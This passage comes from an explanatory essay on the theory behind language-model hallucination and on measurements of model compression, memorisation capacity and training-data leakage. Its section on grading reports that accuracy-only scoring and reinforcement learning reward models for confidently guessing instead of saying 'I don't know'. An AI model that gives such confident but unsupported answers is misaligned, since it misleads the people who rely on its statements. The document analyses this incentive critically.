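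A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements about new captains, because such statements make up about 20% of real text. But the people who write about a new captain know his year of birth, and the model doesn't. If a hundred years are plausible, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound makes this precise:

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; s - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

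Here $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, $F$ and $H$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The bound holds with at least 99% probability, assuming that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely than another. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else. With a million posts, a million false statements for each true one, and perfect calibration, the rate is at least 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

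This version is useless for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term becomes 300/364, or 0.82, and with $s$ at 20% the bound falls below zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a theorem that covers birthdays and also allows for questions and replies of "I don't know". If 20% of 100 million training examples give a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. They also describe a calibrated model that is wrong no more than about 20% of the time, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

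Ordinary training tends to produce calibration. Suppose the statements to which a model assigns high probability make up 70% of what it generates but 80% of real text. Scaling up their probabilities would lower the log loss, so further training can easily improve the model. This pressure no longer applies after reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, though the theorem concerns a slightly different kind of calibration.

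### Giving up calibration isn't enough

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that giving up calibration does not by itself stop a model from erring. The paper says a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. Such a model almost certainly gives some probability to false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true, that a million statements are missing from the training text, and that all the missing ones are equally likely to be true. Then each missing statement has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true. If the model gives any probability to even one of them, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it sometimes states a falsehood.

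That is unsurprising, since the softmax gives every string some probability. Their result about rates is more informative. If 20% of the model's output is new, then with the same numbers there is a 99% chance that at least 18% of its output is false. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound got weaker as the training text grew, which left open the hope that enough text would solve the problem. The new bound depends only on how much of the output is new.

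The theorem doesn't show that all new text is suspect. It depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about people's lunches and birthdays, but a model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum nobody has written down. The framework also defines truth only by the source of the training text. For a model that learned from Wikipedia, a "fact" is a statement that Wikipedia makes, and everything else counts as a hallucination.

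Das and Srivastava's experiment has the same weakness. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated sentence could be a review. The share of sentences the judges rejected closely followed the share that were new. But a sentence that couldn't be a review isn't necessarily false, and n-gram models generalise far less well than Transformers.

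### Facts that don't fit in memory

Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no reason to expect models to invent references, because it concerns facts that occur only once in the training data, and few references do. Even an obscure article usually appears in several indexes and on its author's website. Yet false citations in court filings are among the best-known errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

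Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study that cause on its own. They assume that the model has seen every true statement during training, so there are no unseen facts to guess. Its only task is to recognise those statements among a vast number of plausible false ones, which computer scientists call membership testing, but it has too little memory to store them all exactly.

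A Bloom filter, which dates from 1970, is a standard tool for checking whether an item has been stored. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding an item sets a few bits to 1, at positions calculated from the item. To check an item, a program recalculates its positions and accepts the item if every bit there is 1. The filter never rejects a stored item, but it sometimes accepts one that was never stored, because other items happen to have set the same bits.

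To see how memory limits the errors, imagine that the program stores a random-looking 10-bit fingerprint for each fact and compares a new statement with just one of them. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible fingerprints, so a false statement matches by chance one time in 1,024. An ideal filter achieves this rate with 10 bits per fact (Bloom's own design needs about 44% more). In general, if $q$ is the share of non-facts that the filter accepts,

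$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

False statements far outnumber true ones, so a filter with a 1 in 1,024 chance of accepting each falsehood can still accept many of them. If it stores a million facts and then checks them along with a billion falsehoods, it accepts about 977,000 of the falsehoods, nearly one for every fact it stored. For a captain with 99 plausible wrong years of birth, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is about 9%.

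Guo and Li generalise this to models that give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. When facts are rare among plausible statements, the memory that $n$ facts require is about

$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)\ \text{bits}$$

where $\mu_K$ and $\mu_N$ are the distributions of confidence on facts and non-facts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different they are. They call this a rate-distortion theorem because it relates memory to error.

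When a model has too little memory, the best strategy under log loss is to give all the facts the same high confidence, say 0.95, give a fraction $q$ of the non-facts 0.95 as well, and give the other non-facts 0. No statement gets a middling confidence. The likely reason is that a statement whose fingerprint doesn't match is certainly false and should get 0, while the model can't distinguish a non-fact whose fingerprint does match from a fact, so both should get the same score. Raising the threshold for accepting statements can't remove these errors without also excluding every fact.

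Caution can still help. Guo and Li also analyse filters that may reject some true facts. Their formula implies that, with the same 10 bits per fact, a filter that may reject half the true facts can lower its false acceptances from one in 1,024 to about one in four million. But a model has to be trained to make this trade-off, because one that is optimal for log loss won't make it.

Guo and Li trained two-layer Transformers to recognise a set of 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. With about one parameter per string in the set, most strings outside it got a confidence near 0, but some scored as high as those in it. These confidence distributions needed only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same errors. Giving more weight to recognising strings in the set sharply increased false acceptances.

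They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The overhead was between 14% and 22% in twelve runs. Pretraining made learning faster but had no measurable effect on the final trade-off. These results are close to what the theory predicts, but the task was also close to the one the theory describes. The models learned to recognise strings from labelled examples, whereas a chatbot has to write an answer, and most of what it learns has more structure than a random number.

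### Recognising a true answer and writing one

Kalai and colleagues relate a language model's false statements to the mistakes of a classifier that decides whether a statement is valid. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of valid statements from real text and random errors. Any language model can serve as this classifier by accepting each statement to which it assigns a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible errors.

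The classifier can fail by accepting an error. An accepted error makes up only $1/(2E)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/E$, so this kind of failure is at least twice as common in the model's writing. The classifier can also fail by rejecting valid statements. If the valid statements it rejects make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model must generate rejected statements about 10% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each has a probability of at most $1/E$. The rest are errors. Valid statements are only half of the test, so this failure also counts about double. With $V$ for the number of valid statements and $\delta$ for a form of miscalibration, the result is

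$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate of the classifier} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

In the version of the theorem for questions, $V$ and $E$ count the valid and wrong answers. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of such answers must give wrong answers to at least 19% of the questions.

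Anything that makes validity hard to learn will therefore cause errors in writing. Missing birthdays are one cause, and a badly suited model is another. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it has no basis for choosing between "his mind" and "her mind" after "completely out of", because "he" or "she" is too far back. If both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that the model receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

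### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Shanahan and colleagues predicted that invented answers would vary in this way. The model's failure to abstain needs a further explanation, because post-training could have taught it to say that it didn't know.

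Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about the captain's birth year. Guessing earns 0.4 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The 1-or-0 rewards that some developers use in reinforcement learning have the same effect.

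A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the model answers with confidence $c$ and loses $L$ points when it is wrong, its expected score is

$$c - (1-c)L$$

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if $c > (1-c)L$. To make the two options equal at a chosen confidence $t$, we set $t = (1-t)L$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 40% sure loses 1.4 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

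Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question, so that the model can adjust to it as students do in exams that take marks off for wrong answers. They also want it added to existing tests, because a separate test for hallucination would have little effect while the main ones reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

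*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in Nature, adds evidence from SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. The researchers also had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This simple precaution reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

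The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is weaker evidence that it explains why models still make things up, which is a claim about developers. The experiment shows which method scores better under a given rule, but not that models would become more honest if the popular tests changed, since nobody compared a model trained on the new scores with one trained on the old.

### What the proofs mean for the three views

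Guo and Li's theorem supports the compression view and improves on it. It explains why a lossy copy should contain confident errors instead of gaps, as when the photocopier in Chiang's essay printed clear but wrong room sizes. But the introduction's version of the view predicts that a wrong year will be typical of the captain's time. With fingerprints, a wrong year passes because its fingerprint happens to match, so it needn't be typical. Real models probably make both kinds of error, since dates of birth are only partly random.

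The theorems about unseen facts hold for any predictor, including one with unlimited memory, so they don't favour the compression view. They don't depend on the network's equations either. The argument about grading concerns what developers reward, which none of the three views covers. The network view helps most in explaining the letter-counting case, where the form of the input matters.

The theorem gives mixed support to the navigation view's claim that truth plays no part in generating text. Even when the training text has no errors, a calibrated model produces true and false birthdays by the same process, as Bottou and Schölkopf would expect of a machine that writes fiction. But it gives no reason to expect errors about often-repeated facts such as capital cities, so accuracy should still depend on how well the training text covers a topic.

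Post-training can reward truth directly, but under right-or-wrong grading a false answer scores no lower than no answer. In Guo and Li's experiments, the training labels marked which strings were real, and the model still accepted some that weren't. So even if every step of training depends on what is true, the model's output may still be false.

### Remedies

The explanations call for different remedies, and most of these help with one problem more than another.

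| Remedy | Facts the model never saw | Facts that don't fit in memory | Grading that rewards guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capacity | No help | One more bit per fact halves false acceptances | Fewer reasons to guess, but the same incentive |
| Looking facts up | Helps if a source has the fact | Helps | Guessing still pays when the search fails |
| Abstaining | Helps, at the cost of calibration | Helps, but the model also withholds true facts | Loses points |
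| Penalties for errors | Encourage abstaining | Encourage abstaining | Remove the incentive |

More capacity helps with the obscure captain's birth year only if the year was in the training text. A parish register that records it would help either way. If the year is in neither the weights nor any register, the model's only good option is to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer such questions.

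A simple program proves that last point. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't do other tasks, such as writing a letter. The practical questions are how often a model can abstain and still be useful, and whether it can tell when to abstain. Interpretability researchers have found a circuit for declining to answer in at least one trained network, so part of the necessary mechanism may already exist.

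*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) distinguishes an answer that the evidence supports from one that is true. An outside program can sometimes check whether an answer goes beyond the evidence it was given, but that evidence may be wrong. A checker that relies on an out-of-date timetable will approve the wrong departure time and reject the right one. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the parts of a model can't combine their information without some loss of truthfulness, caution, participation or quality. This theorem concerns excess confidence, whose size depends on how one divides the model into parts. An overconfident answer can still be right, so the theorem doesn't show that every model must give false answers, despite the paper's title.

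### Current models

It is hard to calculate an error rate for a current model from any of these theorems. Outsiders can't count how many facts appear only once in its training text, and nobody knows how much of its memory is used for birthdays or references. Developers deliberately move it away from calibration in post-training, and search gives it facts that its weights don't contain. The theorems also treat each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know", whereas a biography may contain forty claims, some of them vague.

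Models also sometimes make errors about facts they have learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described someone who could be either scientist, then added a fact that ruled one out. With search disabled, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many of the cases where a model answered wrongly, it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

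A second set of 500 questions needed hardly any special knowledge. A question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The Gemini model got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong and the DeepSeek model 36.4%, with GPT and Claude in between.

Hu and colleagues think a common association, such as the one between short distances and walking, outweighs the detail that matters. Their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the choice between the two. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the test results are better evidence than the theorem. More memory or a reference book wouldn't obviously fix this kind of error, because the model already has the facts it needs. Asking the model to check its answer against each condition in the question might help more.

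## Measurements of how much models compress and store

The proofs about limited memory relate a model's errors to the space it has for facts, but they give no figure for that space in a real network. Several groups have tried to measure it, and others have measured how small a model can make a file. People call both "compression", but a model with more space for facts does not necessarily make files smaller.

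### How small a model can make a file

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues compared how well language models and standard programs compress different kinds of data. They used a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia pages from 2006, small greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks, plus random data as a control, because nothing can compress it. They compressed the data with two pretrained language models, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, using arithmetic coding. The standard programs were gzip and LZMA2 for any file, PNG for images and FLAC for sound. They also trained tiny Transformers on the first tenth of the Wikipedia sample. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

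| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Random data | Wikipedia, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
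| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compresses pictures better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. It does so even though the language models received only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the standard programs in the table had the whole file. When gzip is also limited to 2,048 bytes at a time, it shrinks Wikipedia only to 48.1% of its original size.

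Chinchilla's weights can hold few, if any, of these photographs. It compresses them by picking up the patterns in each patch as it reads, so it needs fewer bits per byte towards the end of the patch. The tiny Transformer, which was trained only on Wikipedia, can't do this and makes the photographs more than twice as large.

The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, and part of the saving may come from pages stored in its weights. The photographs are therefore better evidence of a general ability to find patterns, even though Chinchilla compressed them less.

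### Why 8.9% and 1,408.9% are both right

Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model compresses the one-gigabyte Wikipedia sample to 8.9% of its original size. If the recipient doesn't already have the model, sending it too adds 1,400%, for a total of 1,408.9%.

The cost of the model matters less as the amount of text grows. Suppose the percentages in the table stay the same for $D$ gigabytes of similar text. Llama 2 then needs $14 + 0.089D$ gigabytes in total and gzip needs $0.323D$, so they break even at

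$$D = \frac{14}{0.323 - 0.089} \approx 60 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A larger model needs more text before its better compression makes up for the size of its weights. Chinchilla 70B compresses Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size and the 7-billion-parameter version to 10.2%, but the larger model's weights take up another 126 gigabytes. Its total size, including weights, is smaller only after about 6,600 gigabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the best model size depends on the amount of data. For one gigabyte, their Transformer with 3.2 million parameters compresses better than every standard program in the table, even with its weights included.

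More recent results are a little better. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites figures for two large models from 2024 on excerpts from the Pile, a big collection of mixed text. Llama 3.1 405B needs 0.54 bits per byte and DeepSeek V3 needs 0.55. An uncompressed byte has 8 bits, so both models shrink the text to about 7% of its size. The 2023 study used different texts, so we can't tell how much of the gain over Chinchilla's 8.3% is real. The gains must stop at the entropy of the text, which is above zero because writers have some freedom in what they write next.

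### Compression and benchmark scores

Sutskever argued that good compression requires finding the rules behind a text. If so, models that compress better should also do better on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) checked this with 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of recent text: web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. Recent text is less likely to have been in a model's training data, which avoids the problem with the Wikipedia sample. They measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently, so loss per token would not be comparable between models. Every model had the same context length.

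The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 overall and around −0.95 within each area. A correlation of −1 would mean the scores fell exactly on a straight line, with fewer bits always going with a higher score. A model's overall score was typically about 3 points off the line, which is not much more than the change in score that rewording the questions can cause.

The correlation between test scores and compression depends on which text is compressed. Huang and colleagues found it much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics result because these models gave suspiciously high probabilities to the test questions and had probably seen some of them in training. The Qwen models scored higher than their compression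 predicted, so the method can also help identify models trained on test questions.

The study can't show that compression causes ability. A larger model trained on more and better text will usually compress better and score better, so we would see the same linear relationship even if neither affected the other. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a quick way to compare base models.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, question the straight line. They tested newer programming models on a wider range of tasks, including repairing code, explaining it and predicting what it does, in several programming languages. First they trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples, so that a model wouldn't lose points for putting its answer in the wrong format. They found that the logarithm of the score follows a straight line:

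$$\log(\text{score}) = a - b \times \text{bits per character}$$

Under the logarithmic formula, each further reduction in bits per character raises the score by more than the last. Suppose a model scores 20 at 0.5 bits per character and 40 at 0.4. A straight line predicts 60 at 0.3, and the logarithmic formula predicts 80. Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for their formula and 0.115 for the straight line. One of these errors is in the logarithm of the score and the other seems to be in the score itself, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. Neither curve can continue forever, because no score can exceed 100. Both papers find that models that compress code better also tend to write better code, but they differ on how fast the scores rise.

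Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, can look like a stronger challenge, but they measure something else. Their starting point is how tightly the vectors inside a network cluster together, which some researchers also call compression. If the vectors have variance $\lambda_d$ in direction $d$, the measure is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_d \log \lambda_d$$

A direction with a variance of 1 adds nothing to this sum, whereas a direction with a variance of one millionth adds 6.9. A network can therefore get a high value by having many directions that contain almost only noise. Across 18 models, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the number of parameters but only 0.445 with ability. Corrected versions of the measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with ability. These results show that whether "better compression means more intelligence" holds depends on which quantity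 is measured. They don't contradict Huang and colleagues, who used log loss.

### Compression after post-training

Huang and colleagues tested only base models because they consider a fine-tuned model no longer a general-purpose compressor. In the ferry example, suppose reinforcement learning with the real timetable lowers the probability of "noon" from 0.5 to 0.01. The model now gives the right time more often, but it compresses the web worse, because encoding "noon" on each page that lists it takes 6.6 bits instead of 1.

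So bits per character shouldn't be used to rank assistants. But a base model's bits per character might help predict how good an assistant it will become. Huang and colleagues mention early evidence for this in mathematics, but only from Llama models. The prediction should get less accurate as more of an assistant's ability comes from reinforcement learning, because developers could train equally good base models with very different rewards.

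### Separating memorisation from generalisation

A model may give a sentence a high probability because its weights have stored the sentence, or because anyone who knew the language and the subject would find it likely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a second model, the reference, which stands for general knowledge of how such texts go. Their measure comes down to

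$$\text{memorised bits} = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model under study gives to the text $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's probability. Suppose the reference needs 22 bits for "The ferry leaves at noon." and the model under study needs 6. The model has then memorised 16 bits about that sentence. If both need 1 bit for the answer to a simple sum, the model has memorised nothing about it, even though it gives the answer every time.

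The result depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues use one trained on a larger collection that includes the text being measured. This reference may predict a famous poem as well as the model under study does, and the formula would then give zero memorisation even though both models could reproduce the poem. The measure is therefore better at detecting what one model has stored about rare texts than what all models have stored about popular ones.

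Random text avoids this difficulty because it has no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. If a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored information about that sequence. They trained small Transformers on increasingly large sets of these sequences and added up the bits saved. The total rose with the size of the set until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store some 36,000 sequences.

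The plateau was at about 3.6 bits per parameter across models. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no additional data. Training might not find the best way to store the sequences, so the true capacity could be higher.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text. When the training set was small, the models mostly memorised it. As the set approached the models' capacity, they got worse at predicting new text, but once it exceeded that capacity, they improved quickly. One explanation is that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common. This result is the best experimental support so far for the idea that compression leads to generalisation, and it fits Yetman's suggestion that a network could form representations to save space.

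Lack of space to memorise is one reason a network generalises, but a network with room to spare can also generalise because the rule is quicker to learn. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small Transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. They used half of all possible problems for training and the other half for testing. Some models had far more capacity than they needed to memorise the training problems, yet they learned the general rule straight away. Still larger models memorised the problems first and learned the rule only later, a delay known as grokking. According to Song and Ye, larger models memorise faster, and beyond a certain size memorising takes less time than finding the rule.

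### How many bits fit in a parameter

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test whether one can tell which texts a model was trained on. Applying the figure to a model with 70 billion parameters means extrapolating to 3,500 times the size of the largest model used to measure it.

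Other measurements give some idea of how much capacity can vary. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained all the weights of a small model, and also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Developers often share adapters as separate files, so an adapter's capacity limits how much private training data its file could reveal. Song and Ye measured how many random labels their own models could learn. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used artificial facts, which are closer than random data to what people want from a model.

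| Study | What the models stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, all weights trained | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all 2.2 million weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, small adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 to 2.5 |
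| *Physics of Language Models* | Artificial facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for short inputs | 0.785 |

Tan and colleagues confirm the original result for a small model, but they also show how much it depends on the length of training and the location of the weights. Their measurements were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Adapters in the second half of each layer, where ReLU or a similar function acts on each position separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for adapters of nearly the same size in the attention matrices.

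The figure of 2 bits for facts may be lower because the model has to recall a fact when asked about it, which is harder than continuing a sequence it has seen. Song and Ye's task was different again, because their models had to store only one label for each short input. A range of 2 to 4 bits seems reasonable for a well-trained Transformer that is storing as much as it can, but nobody has shown that this range holds for the largest models.

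### Measuring size with obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, does the reverse, estimating a model's size from what it can recall. (This is a different Li from the one in the previous section and from Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The method only requires asking the model questions, so anyone can apply it to commercial models, whose developers often keep the number of parameters secret.

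Li's test starts from 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes at least 9 bits, however clever the model is. Other questions ask for the field of an obscure computer scientist and one piece of that person's work. For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy follows

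$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is about 16 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models.

Part of this fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used six models of increasing size to sort them by difficulty, and removed any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which makes accuracy more likely to rise with size. The trend isn't just a product of this selection, because earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues, which Li cites, found a similar relation for rare facts within a single family of models.

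Inverting the formula gives a rough size for a closed model. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates at the top of the scale are especially uncertain because only two open models in the comparison have more than a trillion parameters. Without extended reasoning, the estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions decline to answer more often and get no credit when they do, so their estimates are lower bounds, and Li doesn't think the models shrank.

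Developers have found ways to make models of a given size more skilled, but apparently not ways to make them store more facts. On many reasoning tests, small recent models match much larger old ones, and under one proposed law, ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that law applied to obscure facts, accuracy on them at a given model size should have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by less than 2 points a year, which Li can't distinguish from no change.

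This supports the most specific part of the compression view. A short program can add numbers, as in Chiang's calculator example, so better training can reduce the space needed to store the skill. No such program can produce the captain's birth year, which takes about 6.6 bits to store if a hundred years are plausible, or two to three parameters at the rates above, plus whatever it takes to connect the year to his name. In Li's test, letting a model write out its reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, and the benefit disappeared for the most obscure facts. Writing more steps may help a model retrieve a fact, but only if its weights contain that fact.

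### Comparing the weights with the training text

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and stores 3.6 bits in each. Its capacity is

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 252 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 31.5 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Suppose the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many recent models of this kind have. Badger and Neligeorge measured 3.92 bytes per token on web text, using a tokenizer with a small vocabulary. At that rate, the training text takes up about 59 terabytes, almost 1,900 times the capacity of the weights. Morris and colleagues put that much text at around 7 terabytes, which seems too low because it would be less than half a byte per token.

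This comparison exaggerates the gap, because text contains a lot of repetition that a good compressor removes. At 0.55 bits per byte, the 59 terabytes would shrink to about 4. The weights could then hold about 0.8% of the information in the text, close to the 1% that Chiang imagined for his server. They could hold this much only if the model used all its capacity to store particular texts and none for grammar, arithmetic or anything else it learned. A capacity of 31.5 gigabytes averages one bit for every 60 tokens of training text, so the model can store very little that is specific to most pages.

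At the same rate, however, a novel of about 600,000 characters compresses to some 41 kilobytes, so its full text would fit into about 92,000 parameters, or roughly one in 760,000 of this model's parameters. By this calculation, the weights could hold thousands of complete novels while keeping almost nothing of the average web page.

### Verbatim recall

Researchers usually test whether a model has stored a passage by giving it the beginning and checking whether it continues word for word. Morris and colleagues point out that a correct continuation doesn't prove the model stored the passage. A model that continues "cat cat cat" with another "cat" has only followed a pattern, and researchers can make a model produce almost any string with a sufficiently contrived prompt. The test therefore needs a comparison with passages that were not in the training data.

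That comparison used passages of 64 tokens, with the first 32 as the prompt. When the training set was very small, the models completed every training passage exactly. As the set grew, the success rate fell until it was nearly the same as for new passages, some of which the models could also complete exactly.

Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from the training text, which they say was extremely important for the measurement. Ordinary web text contains many copies of popular passages, and training can lower the loss on the same words further with each copy. The result therefore describes a passage that occurs once in a very large collection. It does not rule out memorization of song lyrics, well-known books or a standard licence that appears in thousands of programs.

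A weaker kind of leak reveals only that a text was in the training data. In a membership test, an outsider measures a model's loss on the text and guesses that the model trained on it if the loss is low. In one case the test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, even though the model couldn't complete a single training passage.

More training data also makes this test fail. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the test scored 0.96 with about 0.8 training tokens per parameter and 0.55 with about seven. Llama 3.1 405B had about 37 tokens per parameter, and smaller recent models often have hundreds, so the loss on an average page should be almost no help in telling whether the page was in the training data. Someone who wants to prove that a model was trained on their website would need to look for something more distinctive, such as a password or a deliberate mistake that appears nowhere else.

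How much a model stores also depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training records for a task and compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the correct answers, while in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it only receives rewards for answers it has generated. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones, and GRPO stored none. A model guessing at random would need about 100 million guesses to find an eight-digit secret and earn a reward. On a simple addition task, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about its particular examples as GRPO did at the same accuracy.

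This gives developers with confidential records a reason to train with rewards rather than worked answers when either would work. However, the experiment used small adapters and artificial secrets, and it doesn't cover records that appear in the prompt rather than in the answer. Reinforcement learning also doesn't remove what the base model has already stored.

### Where "compressed copy" is accurate

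The phrase is exactly right for a text that somebody has encoded with a model. For the weights alone, it is right about some texts and wrong about most. JPEG compression loses fine detail all over a picture. A language model probably loses detail much less evenly, since its capacity is tiny compared with its training text but large compared with any one document. Chiang's comparison therefore overstates how much the model keeps of the average page and may understate how much it keeps of a famous one.

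This matters in disputes about copyright and privacy. A developer can correctly say that 31.5 gigabytes can't contain all 59 terabytes of the training text. But a novelist whose book appears on thousands of websites can reply that storing her book takes only 92,000 parameters, and that an average can't rule out its being there. Finding out requires testing the model on that book and comparing the result with that of a model that never trained on it. Counting bits can't settle whether the law should treat weights that can reproduce a book as a copy of it.

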